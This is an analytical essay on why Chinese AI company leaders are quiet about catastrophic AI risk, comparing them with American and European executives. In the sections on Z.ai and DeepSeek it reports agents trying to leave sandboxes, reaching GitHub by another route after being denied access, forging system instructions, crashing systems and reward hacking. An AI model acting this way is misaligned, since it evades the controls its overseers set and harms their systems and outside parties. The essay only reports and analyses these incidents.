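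A pledge organised by a state body is poor evidence of private worry, because a company may sign it to please officials. The Seoul commitments are more revealing, since Zhipu joined them when most Chinese developers did not, and agreed to publish a specific document by a specific date. Its failure to do so suggests low priority rather than fear of publishing, because Chinese officials had by then published their own framework on the same risks, which gave a Chinese company good reason to think it could do the same.

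### Z.ai holds back a model's weights

Between August and October 2026, several Chinese companies took steps that look more like concern. The most substantial was Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August. Semafor reported Z.ai's claim that the model outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, and in widely used VMware and Apache projects.

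Z.ai normally publishes its models' weights, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it delayed publishing those of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. In a staged release like this, people can at first use the model only through the developer, which can refuse requests and cut off abusers. The delay also gives programmers time to repair the flaws that the model can find. Z.ai offered maintainers of open-source software a scan of their code by a GLM model.

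Z.ai acknowledged on X that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public, so the delay was only a temporary safeguard. But it is an example of a Chinese company changing a release because of what the model could do, a month after Tang Jie had promised his staff "extreme safety governance".

The delay fits Eric Xu's theory that concern comes with capability, since Z.ai took this precaution with a model it considered close to the American frontier. It also fits commercial motives. A benchmark result that shows a model is dangerous also advertises how good it is, and customers who can't download a model have to pay Z.ai to use it. Z.ai may also have wanted to influence regulation. Beijing may introduce tiered rules for open-weight models, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and a company that had already shown restraint would be better placed to shape them.

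Z.ai's precaution was also aimed much more at what people might do with GLM-5.3 than at what the model might do by itself. In September, researchers at Alibaba tested their own Qwen3.8 against models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Colville reports that they found GLM-5.3 the most likely to try to leave its sandbox in search of answers. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, but its researchers reported that Qwen3.8 made such attempts too, which makes the study easier to believe. They didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded.

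### DeepSeek and agents that game their rewards

Leaving a sandbox to look for answers is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its designers didn't intend. The best-known example is from 2016, when OpenAI researchers, including Amodei, trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets, which earned more points than finishing the race.

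OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main reason its agents broke into Hugging Face. The technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 describe milder forms of the problem. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training. DeepSeek disclosed more than the others, reporting that its model reached GitHub by another route after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. According to Colville, no Chinese laboratory has reported a model breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or attacking an outside organisation.

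DeepSeek has also worked to mitigate reward hacking by agents, which Concordia AI covered in its newsletter of 15 October. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that DeepSeek advises users to restrict agents' permissions, isolate complex tasks and have a person approve important operations.

A company that wasn't worried about catastrophe would do much of this anyway, because an agent that cheats on its training tasks learns less, and one that crashes the servers wastes scarce computing power. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is therefore weak evidence about whether Liang Wenfeng fears losing control of AI. Publishing the embarrassing details is slightly stronger evidence, because DeepSeek could have fixed the problem quietly, as MiniMax may have done. MiniMax has written about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, but not about whether its agents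 try to leave their sandboxes.

These papers are also evidence that the subject isn't banned. In June Alibaba's Qwen team described reward hacking in a public paper as "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". That is close to the theoretical argument for expecting powerful AI to depart from human intentions, though the team was writing for engineers and drew no conclusion about humanity.

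### ByteDance's department and Kimi's limits

In August ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, equal in rank to Seed (its main AI research team) and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok). According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department grew out of a data team from 2023, and its work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. This is probably the "new safety department" at ByteDance that Concordia mentioned two months later.

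TechNode's description of the department doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control, and Wang's background suggests a focus on content moderation. The department is therefore much weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than its name implies. ByteDance also had a regulatory reason to reorganise. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that measures ten Chinese institutions issued in April require companies to set up AI ethics committees.

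On 29 October, Concordia reported that Moonshot limits the use of Kimi for offensive hacking, a danger that could become catastrophic. The limits' effect depends on where Moonshot applies them. Limits on its own service wouldn't bind someone who runs a downloaded copy, and people can often train refusals out of an open-weight model.

A draft cybercrime law gave Moonshot a reason to act whether or not Yang Zhilin was worried. NDTV reports that the law would require companies to monitor their models and prevent people from using them to write malicious code. Foreign customers may be another reason, since a business that gives an agent access to its computers will want to know that the agent won't attack someone else's computers.

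Biology would be a better test of what executives believe, because companies have had less outside pressure to act on it. Mint reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers got Kimi's agents to reveal how to produce biological weapons and carry out assassinations. If Moonshot tested its next model for biological risks, published the results and held back the weights until its safeguards worked, all before any rule required it, it would be hard to attribute Yang's silence to low concern. This test will soon be less reliable. Concordia reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology, so a company that acts late may only be preparing for an inspection.

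## Whether American executives are the exception

Yang Zhilin's silence about AI catastrophe needs a special explanation only if executives in his position normally talk about it. A company head who never mentions catastrophe looks strange next to Dario Amodei, but fairly ordinary next to the head of a French AI company or an American chip maker. Some people therefore ask instead why a few American executives talk about catastrophe at all. People who sell a product seldom describe it as a threat to humanity, so on this view Chinese executives are behaving as executives usually do.

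Other countries are useful here because they show how common silence is where nobody fears the Chinese state.

### Executives outside America and China

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, has rejected talk of superhuman AI for years. "I don't believe in AGI," he said in 2024 (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*). In February 2026 he told French media that the extreme risks were still science fiction and that Altman and Amodei were deliberately diverting attention (Ta Nea, 2026, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε*). He was more afraid that a few American chatbots would influence how people think and vote.

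After the slowdown call, Mensch told CNBC that the American debate was "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). Mistral had no plans to slow down. But Mensch accepted that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, and said that Mistral gives its business customers systems to monitor them. Like Tencent's Yao Shunyu, he treated uncontrolled AI as a product quality problem.

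On 13 November Mensch urged the European Union's leaders to move faster. Mistral sees the calls for a slowdown as an American tactic to strengthen a technological lead, according to an AFP report in Boursorama's *IA* (2026). PulseAugur's *Mistral AI CEO slams US rivals' 'fear marketing' on AI regulation* reports that Mensch has also complained of "fear marketing", the phrase Chinese media used, but the article is an automated summary of a French broadcast report and may be inaccurate.

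The French state is unlikely to punish Mensch for warning about AI, yet he agrees with his government. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that the calls for a slowdown came from the "top of the class", who wanted to stay ahead by making everyone behind them slow down (translated from the German in stol.it's *Europa beurteilt US-Warnungen vor KI-Apokalypse skeptisch*). A company that is behind and a government that wants it to catch up have the same interest. Chinese executives who sound like their Foreign Ministry may do so only because they share its interest in catching up.

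Daniel Abbou, who heads the German AI association, told the same outlet that the discussion didn't matter to European firms because they first had to catch up technologically. He was saying that they have more urgent problems, which is a little different from Eric Xu's view that companies behind the frontier can't yet see the danger.

Naver, the South Korean search company, published an AI Safety Framework in June 2024 that covers both misuse and loss of control. G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, published one in February 2025 that covers biological and hacking threats. Both companies had signed the same Seoul commitments as Zhipu, though neither company's chief executive is known abroad for warning about catastrophe. A company can evidently publish plans for such risks while its leader says little about them, which makes Zhipu's failure to publish a framework harder to excuse.

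SoftBank's Masayoshi Son, one of OpenAI's largest investors, does talk about superintelligence. Like DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, he was describing an ambition when he told shareholders in June 2024 that AI 10,000 times smarter than people could arrive within ten years and that he was born to bring it about.

These cases support the idea that warnings are rare outside America, but Mensch often says publicly that the warnings are wrong, whereas the heads of the large Chinese developers have mostly avoided the argument. The comparison with France can explain only why Chinese executives don't warn about catastrophe. Reluctance to contradict Xi might explain why they don't dismiss it either.

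### Huang and Zuckerberg

American executives disagree among themselves too. Jensen Huang ran Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for training AI, until he resigned on 12 November 2026, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September he put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at 0%, having earlier advised companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). The 0% figure covers only about four years, so it doesn't show how he rates the risk after that.

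Huang sounded less cautious when asked whether AI development needed to slow down. "We should go as fast as we can irrespective of anybody else," he said in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, though he added that companies should never ship unsafe products. By early October, he had also challenged Amodei in person about his warnings at the White House, according to Stan's *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (2026).

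Huang told a conference that safety was an engineering matter and that people could control AI systems because people had built them, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Gong Ke, the Chinese government adviser, made a similar argument in Hong Kong in December. Unlike Gong, Huang had no official line from Beijing to follow, but he had a financial interest in selling chips, and Trump agreed with him.

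Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took a milder position. On 15 September he wrote that each laboratory had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months without asking others to do the same. He recommended spending most computing power on "serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He was presenting the application-first outlook as a safety policy. He also argued that customers would reject agents that didn't follow their instructions and that companies would be liable for harm, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*.

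Zuckerberg also worried about foreign competition. In an August essay, he wrote that a policy delaying the release of American models by even a month could seriously damage American leadership, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. A Chinese founder could say the same about Chinese models without any pressure from officials.

So an executive can live in a country where others warn loudly about catastrophe and still decline to join them. Huang and Zuckerberg are reasonable comparisons for executives at Huawei and Tencent, but imperfect ones for Liang or Yang, because Nvidia mainly sells chips and Meta has a huge advertising business.

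### Where the American warnings come from

Some American founders worried about AI before they founded AI companies. In early 2015, about ten months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post. Chan quotes the line in *China is scared of AI* (2026) and observes that such warnings aren't part of Chinese technology culture.

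Musk, who in 2014 had compared developing AI to summoning a demon, founded OpenAI with Altman and others. Amodei worked there before leaving with several colleagues to set up Anthropic in 2021. All three men were therefore part of OpenAI, whose founders were motivated partly by fear of what AGI might do in the wrong hands. This shared background makes their agreement in September 2026 weaker evidence than three independent warnings would be. The silence of nine Chinese executives is also weaker evidence than it looks.

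The Chinese companies started differently. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Z.ai out of a university laboratory, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were internet companies long before they trained a language model. Nvidia and Meta also had other businesses first. These origins explain the split within America fairly well, and the explanation doesn't depend on what anyone is allowed to say.

This explanation works less well for Mistral, whose founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Arthur Mensch had worked at DeepMind, where people took the danger seriously, but he was still unconvinced of it when he left.

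Employees keep raising the subject. In July 2026 staff who shared the worry expressed it in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, whose title closely resembles that of Amodei's later essay. In early September, a few days before Amodei published the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives", according to Constantin.

An American chief executive whose researchers fear a catastrophe would have trouble keeping them if he dismissed the idea. Talking about it may also attract worried researchers, who then expect him to continue. A Chinese chief executive faces much less of this pressure if the engineers who told the Wall Street Journal that the danger was distant are typical of his staff.

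### The charge of self-interest

Warnings can also bring American companies rules that suit them. Amodei asked for an exemption from competition law so that leading developers could work out safety measures together. Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning in Darmstadt, called this "self-service with a safety label" (translated from the German in stol.it), because a few large firms would decide for themselves what counts as dangerous. Abbou suspected a more practical motive, that the Americans lacked the computing power to keep up their current pace.

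A company that calls its own technology powerful enough to threaten the world is also advertising it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for market dominance before they sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing before a stock market listing, while others thought he hadn't gone nearly far enough.

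American officials have made the same charge. Constantin reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", and that a senior Pentagon official spoke of a coordinated campaign of fearmongering.

The best reply is that Altman wrote his post in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so he had no lead to protect and no shares in it to sell. Self-interest may have influenced which remedies he and Amodei now propose, and how loudly, but it is a poor explanation for why they began to worry.

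The companies have also given up products and contracts. In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet its safety standards. Earlier in the year Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither decision looks like mere publicity, but Anthropic's concerns were autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and OpenAI had good commercial reasons not to sell a model that might attack third parties. Zuckerberg delayed a product for months without claiming that humanity was in danger, so a company can accept a costly delay out of ordinary caution about liability.

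The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger limits, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that outsiders could check. An executive who believes in the danger might reasonably set that condition, since stopping alone could hand the lead to someone less careful. The condition also allows an executive to call for a pause without expecting to make one soon.

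### Weak safety practice outside China

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to protections for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, then graded nine companies in six areas. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area scores. An A is worth 4.0 points and an F close to zero.

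| Company | Home | Grade | Score | Leader's response to the slowdown call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | Amodei made it |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | Altman backed it |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, American-owned | C | 2.01 | Demis Hassabis backed it |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | Zuckerberg rejected coordination |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | No comment |
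| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | No comment |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | Musk backed it |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | No known response |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | Mensch rejected it |

One American, one Chinese and one European company failed overall. The three Chinese companies average 0.74 points, while Meta, xAI and Mistral, the three non-Chinese companies outside the top three, average 0.77. The gap between Chinese and other companies therefore comes almost entirely from the top three, and weak safety practice is not limited to China. Every company outside the top three got an F in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

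xAI is the most instructive case. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, but the reviewers found no evidence that his company had a meaningful safety team. Z.ai scored higher although its founder doesn't campaign about the danger, and it was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. But the institute attributed Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation, which makes it weaker evidence of what Tang Jie believes.

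The index is biased against secretive companies because reviewers rely mostly on what companies disclose. One indicator also measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so the grades partly measure the silence in question. Another gives companies credit for endorsing the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised. But these are only two of 37 indicators, and they can't explain the large gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

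### How unusual the warnings are

The table is also evidence against a strong version of the outlier argument. Leaders of four of the six non-Chinese companies backed slowing down, so warnings are more common than not among the best-known Western developers. They look unusual only in a larger group that includes Nvidia, SoftBank, Naver and G42, most of which don't build leading models.

If the four supporters had been scattered at random among the nine companies, all four would have ended up outside China about 12% of the time, so the pattern isn't very surprising. Adding the other six large Chinese developers, which have no known supporters among their leaders, lowers the figure to about 1%. Adding companies from other countries that also have no known supporters would raise it again. These calculations also treat the executives as independent, although three of the four supporters have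 ties to OpenAI.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation of the pattern, but something other than politics could explain it. The companies whose leaders backed the call include the three that the institute's reviewers ranked highest on safety, and those three also make some of the most advanced models. Xu's theory about distance from the frontier could explain much of this, as could the history of who founded which company.

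If silence is normal outside a few firms, Chinese executives' silence can be explained without a political cause specific to China, though there may still be one. The French and Korean cases show only that many Chinese executives would probably say little about catastrophe even if they were free to speak.

Politics might still explain why China has had no exceptions. Amodei and Altman kept up their warnings while their president called the danger a hoax, and their companies went on selling models. A Chinese founder who contradicted Xi as openly would be taking a much greater risk. If one Chinese founder in ten would warn as Amodei does in the absence of political pressure, that pressure could explain why the tenth stays quiet, even if ordinary business incentives explain the silence of the other nine.

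Employees may be a better test than founders because there are thousands of them. If people as worried as Coxon work at Chinese laboratories, a few should eventually resign and say why. If private surveys found many such people and none of them ever spoke publicly, fear would be a much better explanation for the silence than it is now.

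## How the causes combine

Fear of the state, commercial pressure, doubt and distance from the frontier may all help to keep Chinese executives quiet about catastrophe. But an explanation that includes a bit of each would fit almost any evidence. There are 262,144 ways (4⁹) to assign one of these four causes to each of nine companies' leaders, and some will fit whatever the leaders say. A mixed explanation is useful only if it specifies how the causes combine, because that determines what would get an executive to speak.

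### Four structures

Causes can combine in at least four ways:

- Each cause is enough by itself. An executive is unworried, wary of officials and anxious about his share price, and any one of these would keep him quiet.
- Different executives have different causes. One has never thought much about catastrophe, while another is frightened and dares not say so.
- Different statements have different causes. The same executive doesn't raise the danger because it doesn't worry him, and doesn't back a slowdown because officials have attacked the idea.
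- One cause produces another. Political control leaves so little open argument about AI that executives never become worried, so they have nothing to hide.

When each cause is enough by itself, it is hard to show that any of them matters. Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. If two people each give a man a fatal dose of poison, this test would clear them both, because either dose alone would have killed him. British and American courts hold both liable anyway. Someone who applied the same test to a Chinese founder might find that he would stay quiet if only political pressure or only commercial pressure were removed, and wrongly conclude that neither matters.

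Low concern may be the only cause of some executives' silence about catastrophe, even where the state could punish them for speaking. A founder who isn't worried never has to decide whether a warning would be safe, so the state's power over him doesn't affect what he says about catastrophe. It would start to affect what he says if he became worried.

An executive will warn about AI catastrophe only if he is worried, feels politically safe and can afford the commercial cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these conditions have independent probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The chance of a warning is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. Removing political fear alone raises it to 15%, so among nine executives we would expect one or two warnings instead of perhaps one or none. That multiplies the expected warnings by 2.5 but still leaves 85% of executives silent, so fear can fairly be described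 as mattering a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which figure is used. A claim that the silence is "60% political" would therefore have no clear meaning.

There is some evidence that the causes differ from person to person. The consultant Alex Lu, Ray Von of OpenPie and the DeepSeek engineer objected to different things about the American executives' statements, but none of the three heads a large developer.

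The September record better fits different causes for different statements. China Daily's editorial attacked the call for a slowdown, but also said that China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", as The Straits Times reports. Executives could therefore discuss the topic, but endorsing a slowdown was risky. Low concern could explain why an executive didn't raise the topic, and constraint could explain why he didn't endorse a slowdown. But constraint may not have been necessary, because companies releasing models quickly had an ordinary business reason not to endorse a slower pace. Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month that autumn, according to NDTV Profit.

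### Whether limited debate keeps concern from forming

Kuran and Sunstein's work suggests that political control may produce sincere low concern by leaving people with little open argument to learn from. Constraint and low concern would then no longer be competing explanations.

The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang makes the best case for the first half of this argument, that open debate is missing. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, published in Lawfare, Wang (2026) attributes the quiet to "control, not consent". American AI companies face lawsuits from parents, campaigns by labour groups and investigations by journalists. In China, she argues, the state has dismantled the organisations that could turn private worry into public pressure. People can complain online about scams or lost jobs, but they can't easily organise.

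Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later a planned national internet identity system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Censors have also removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

None of these cases involved catastrophic risk. Lao was criticising state surveillance, and one of the censored complaints was about a ban on foreign products. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports a closer case, in which posts about self-driving car crashes attracted wide attention before censors removed them. Those posts concerned an AI product that had hurt people. If censors treated an accident with a Chinese AI agent the same way, the public would lose some of the evidence that might cause concern,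 though executives would probably still hear about it through the industry.

Wang also argues that control affects how founders see their own role. She says they learned an "I know my place" mentality from cases like that of Manus. The authorities barred that AI company's executives from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta. The head of the robot maker Unitree always says he builds humanoid robots because it makes money. Wang quotes the analyst Afra Wang: "The companies build. The state then decides what it has been built for." On this view, political control helped to produce the application-first culture. That is plausible, but price wars and poor customers would have pushed these companies towards applications under any government. Liang Wenfeng also spoke freely to investors about what he thought AGI was for.

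Chinese readers hear a good deal about catastrophe, although Wang's account seems to imply otherwise. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays about superintelligence. All four essays appeared to be freely accessible in China. Two of them, Amodei's January essay and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control, probably had more than a million readers each. Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on what they summarised. One user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car that had already gone off a cliff.

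Only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned competition between China and the United States, although it was central to all four essays. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. According to AI Frontiers, individual writers and editors most likely chose to make such cuts, though some may have thought their readers preferred technology to geopolitics. If this was self-censorship, it applied to criticism of the Party and not to the possibility that AI might kill everyone.

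The strong version of the argument, that executives have never come across the idea of AI catastrophe, is false. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the assumption that China has no conversation about these risks "quite silly". Concern has also developed under the same political system. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described a significant shift over two years in how China's AI community saw safety.

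A weaker version remains plausible, because people can have access to an idea without paying it much attention. Chen and Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) with university students in Beijing between 2015 and 2017. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that they gave some of the roughly 1,400 students free tools for bypassing internet censorship. Without further encouragement, fewer than 5% used the tools to read foreign news.

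Other students also received newsletters about foreign websites and took news quizzes for small cash rewards over four months. Their reading time on The New York Times' Chinese site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading blocked sites after the rewards ended, and their trust in the Chinese government fell by about 21%. The researchers thought students had initially shown little interest mainly because they underestimated the value of the news, and less, if at all, because of fear or political indifference.

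*Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), a study of Tsinghua and Peking University students, found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. The students may have been sincere, but Chen and Yang's results suggest that sincere opinions can depend on what people have not been encouraged to read.

The comparison with executives is loose. Chen and Yang studied blocked political news, whereas the AI essays weren't blocked and found a large audience on their own. A founder who hires AI researchers is also much more likely to come across the argument than a student was to look up a banned newspaper. But a Chinese founder probably has nobody who keeps pressing him on it, so he can read Amodei and hear nothing more about it for the rest of the year. Altman and Amodei have had to answer worried colleagues, researchers who resigned, and campaigners.

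Worry about jobs is a problem even for this weaker version. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of AI replacing workers has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy specialists and, apparently, senior officials. China doesn't permit independent unions, so people evidently became worried without organised opposition. But in a University College London survey reported by the South China Morning Post, fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find work. However, 96% of those surveyed used AI at work every week, so they may be people who benefit from it.

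If Sheehan is right, the weaker version needs a reason why catastrophe differs from unemployment. The best one is that people can learn about layoffs from a relative who has lost a job, but can learn about loss of control only from arguments or test results. Limited debate should therefore matter more for catastrophe than for unemployment. It should matter least to people at the laboratories who have seen a model cheat on its tests, and executives can easily talk to those people. Limited debate probably reduces concern somewhat, but nobody has measured its effect on executives.

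### Removing one cause at a time

The three executives below illustrate how the causes might combine. All three start with little worry about catastrophe and some fear of officials. For each, we remove one cause, leave the others in place, and ask whether he would speak. The executives are invented types, so our conclusions about them are not findings about real people.

The head of a listed start-up has shareholders who expect a better model every few months. He would still say little if political pressure disappeared, because he isn't worried and has a share price to protect. He would probably also stay quiet without commercial pressure, as Liang did while he was funding DeepSeek himself. If he became worried, he could partly break his silence about the danger by restricting a release and explaining it in the government's own words about loss of control, with little risk to his standing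 with officials. So low concern is the main cause of that silence. But even if he were worried, he wouldn't back Amodei's slowdown plan, because pressure from officials and pressure from shareholders would each be enough to stop him.

A founder whose laboratory is partly state-owned has officials as both regulators and shareholders. Even if he no longer feared punishment, those officials would still want rapid adoption, and he might well agree with them. If he became worried about catastrophe, he could raise it with them privately, which might achieve more than an interview. Outsiders would see no change even if he were very worried, so public silence reveals less about the views of this type of executive than of any other. He would probably speak in public only if he were both worried and free of political pressure.

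Huawei is the obvious example of a sanctioned hardware company. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* describes it as the most striking symbol of China's resilience, with its Ascend chips powering the country's AI boom. Even without political pressure, the chairman of such a company would still reject a plan that tightened controls on chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had nothing to fear from Beijing, also rejected a slowdown. If sanctions and sales stopped mattering to the chairman, fear of siding with the Americans could still keep him from endorsing the plan. He might say more about the danger itself after seeing more capable models, if Eric Xu was sincere in saying that Chinese developers are too far behind to perceive the risks.

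These results depend on the starting assumption. If the head of the start-up is already privately worried, lifting political pressure might be enough to get him to speak, at least about the danger.

They also assume that the pressure disappears today. If an executive's lack of concern comes partly from years of hearing little debate, it would persist for some time after the pressure lifted. He might have become worried long ago if he had spent his whole career amid open debate.

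### What a mixed explanation must predict

Anyone who attributes the silence to both constraint and low concern should say in advance how the two combine for particular executives and statements. Otherwise they can explain a new warning by saying the executive is no longer afraid to speak, and continued silence by saying the executive has little concern.

If each cause is enough by itself to keep executives quiet, no single change should make much difference. Executives would not start warning of catastrophe if officials clearly permitted it, or if foreign customers demanded safer agents. If a burst of executives did speak frankly soon after either change, the explanation would be wrong for those executives.

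If executives are quiet about AI catastrophe for different reasons, they should start to speak about it at different times and after different events, such as losing a foreign contract or training a more capable model. If executives at all nine companies began to warn about it within a few weeks of an official signal, a shared political cause would be much more likely.

If the causes differ from one statement to another, executives should readily support a slowdown that Beijing had endorsed and that treated Chinese companies fairly, even if they had never warned about the danger. A slowdown might reduce their revenue, so a refusal would suggest commercial pressure.

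The idea that political control produces low concern makes the most distinctive prediction, which is that executives' concern will lag behind official signals. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi raised loss of control at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general in January 2026, then applied it to AI in July. If executives were hiding their worry, they should speak soon after such signals. If political control kept them from forming the worry, it should grow slowly as people around them argue about the subject, starting with those in close contact with the foreign debate. If they simply find the danger unconvincing, more argument should change little.

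Researchers could test whether limited debate explains low concern by adapting Chen and Yang's method. They would pay randomly chosen engineers at several laboratories to spend a few months reading and discussing the strongest arguments for and against expecting a catastrophe. A year later, they would anonymously survey these engineers and colleagues who had not taken part. If the participants were no more worried than their colleagues, limited debate would be a poor explanation for the engineers' low concern. If they were much more worried, researchers would still need to find out whether executives would respond the same way.

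## How analysts have read the evidence

Outsiders infer what people in China think about AI catastrophe from speeches, policy documents, research papers and conversations. Their readings seem to contradict one another, but they are often describing different people. Concordia AI and analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, have described growing concern, while the analyst Kyle Chan wrote in The New York Times in September 2026 that China "doesn't fret as much" about AI as a threat to humanity. Few of these analysts ask why company heads say so little about the risk.

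### Concern that began with scientists

According to Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, scientists were the first people in China to voice worry about AI catastrophe prominently, from about 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, the laboratory director who told the Hong Kong forum in 2026 that development was paramount, co-wrote a paper on the dangers of AGI. He and his colleagues described how a system that improves itself could set off an intelligence explosion, and argued that without enough countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". As of 2024, Gao was the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen officials.

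By July 2024, at a conference in Shanghai, Gao was describing AGI as a distant possibility. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, as saying at the same conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Gao had thus accepted the argument for catastrophe without finding it urgent, and a company founder who has read the same argument could easily do the same.

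Sheehan then traced the idea through official documents. An expert committee at the science ministry called in September 2021 for AI to stay "always under human control", and Xi used nearly the same words in October 2023. In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. They didn't say which dangers they meant, but Sheehan inferred that they had large threats to public safety in mind, because the call came after food safety, drug safety and biosecurity, and they dealt with AI-made content in another part of the document. But an official commentary mentioned jobs and privacy instead, and he called the overall picture mixed.

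This is good evidence about scientists and fairly good evidence about officials. It makes a ban on the whole topic unlikely. Sheehan says much less about companies, beyond noting that the leading ones had published relatively little safety research, unlike their American counterparts.

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries that same summer and found similar fears in each. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and kept statements that acknowledged extreme dangers. They say they weren't trying to describe the debate over how likely those dangers are. Their method would have found worried scientists even if 99 in 100 scientists disagreed with them, so it shows that such views existed and that people could publish them, but not how common they were.

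Of the 12 Chinese statements the paper prints as examples, seven come from official documents, five from academics, and none from a serving company executive. The American examples include Dario Amodei, but he was answering senators at a public hearing, which Chinese founders seldom face. The paper also gives priority to officials and the academics who advise them, which partly explains the absence of Chinese executives.

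### What the state wanted

In February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris and presented it as China's counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Singer and colleagues studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. They judged that the experts behind it were genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions.

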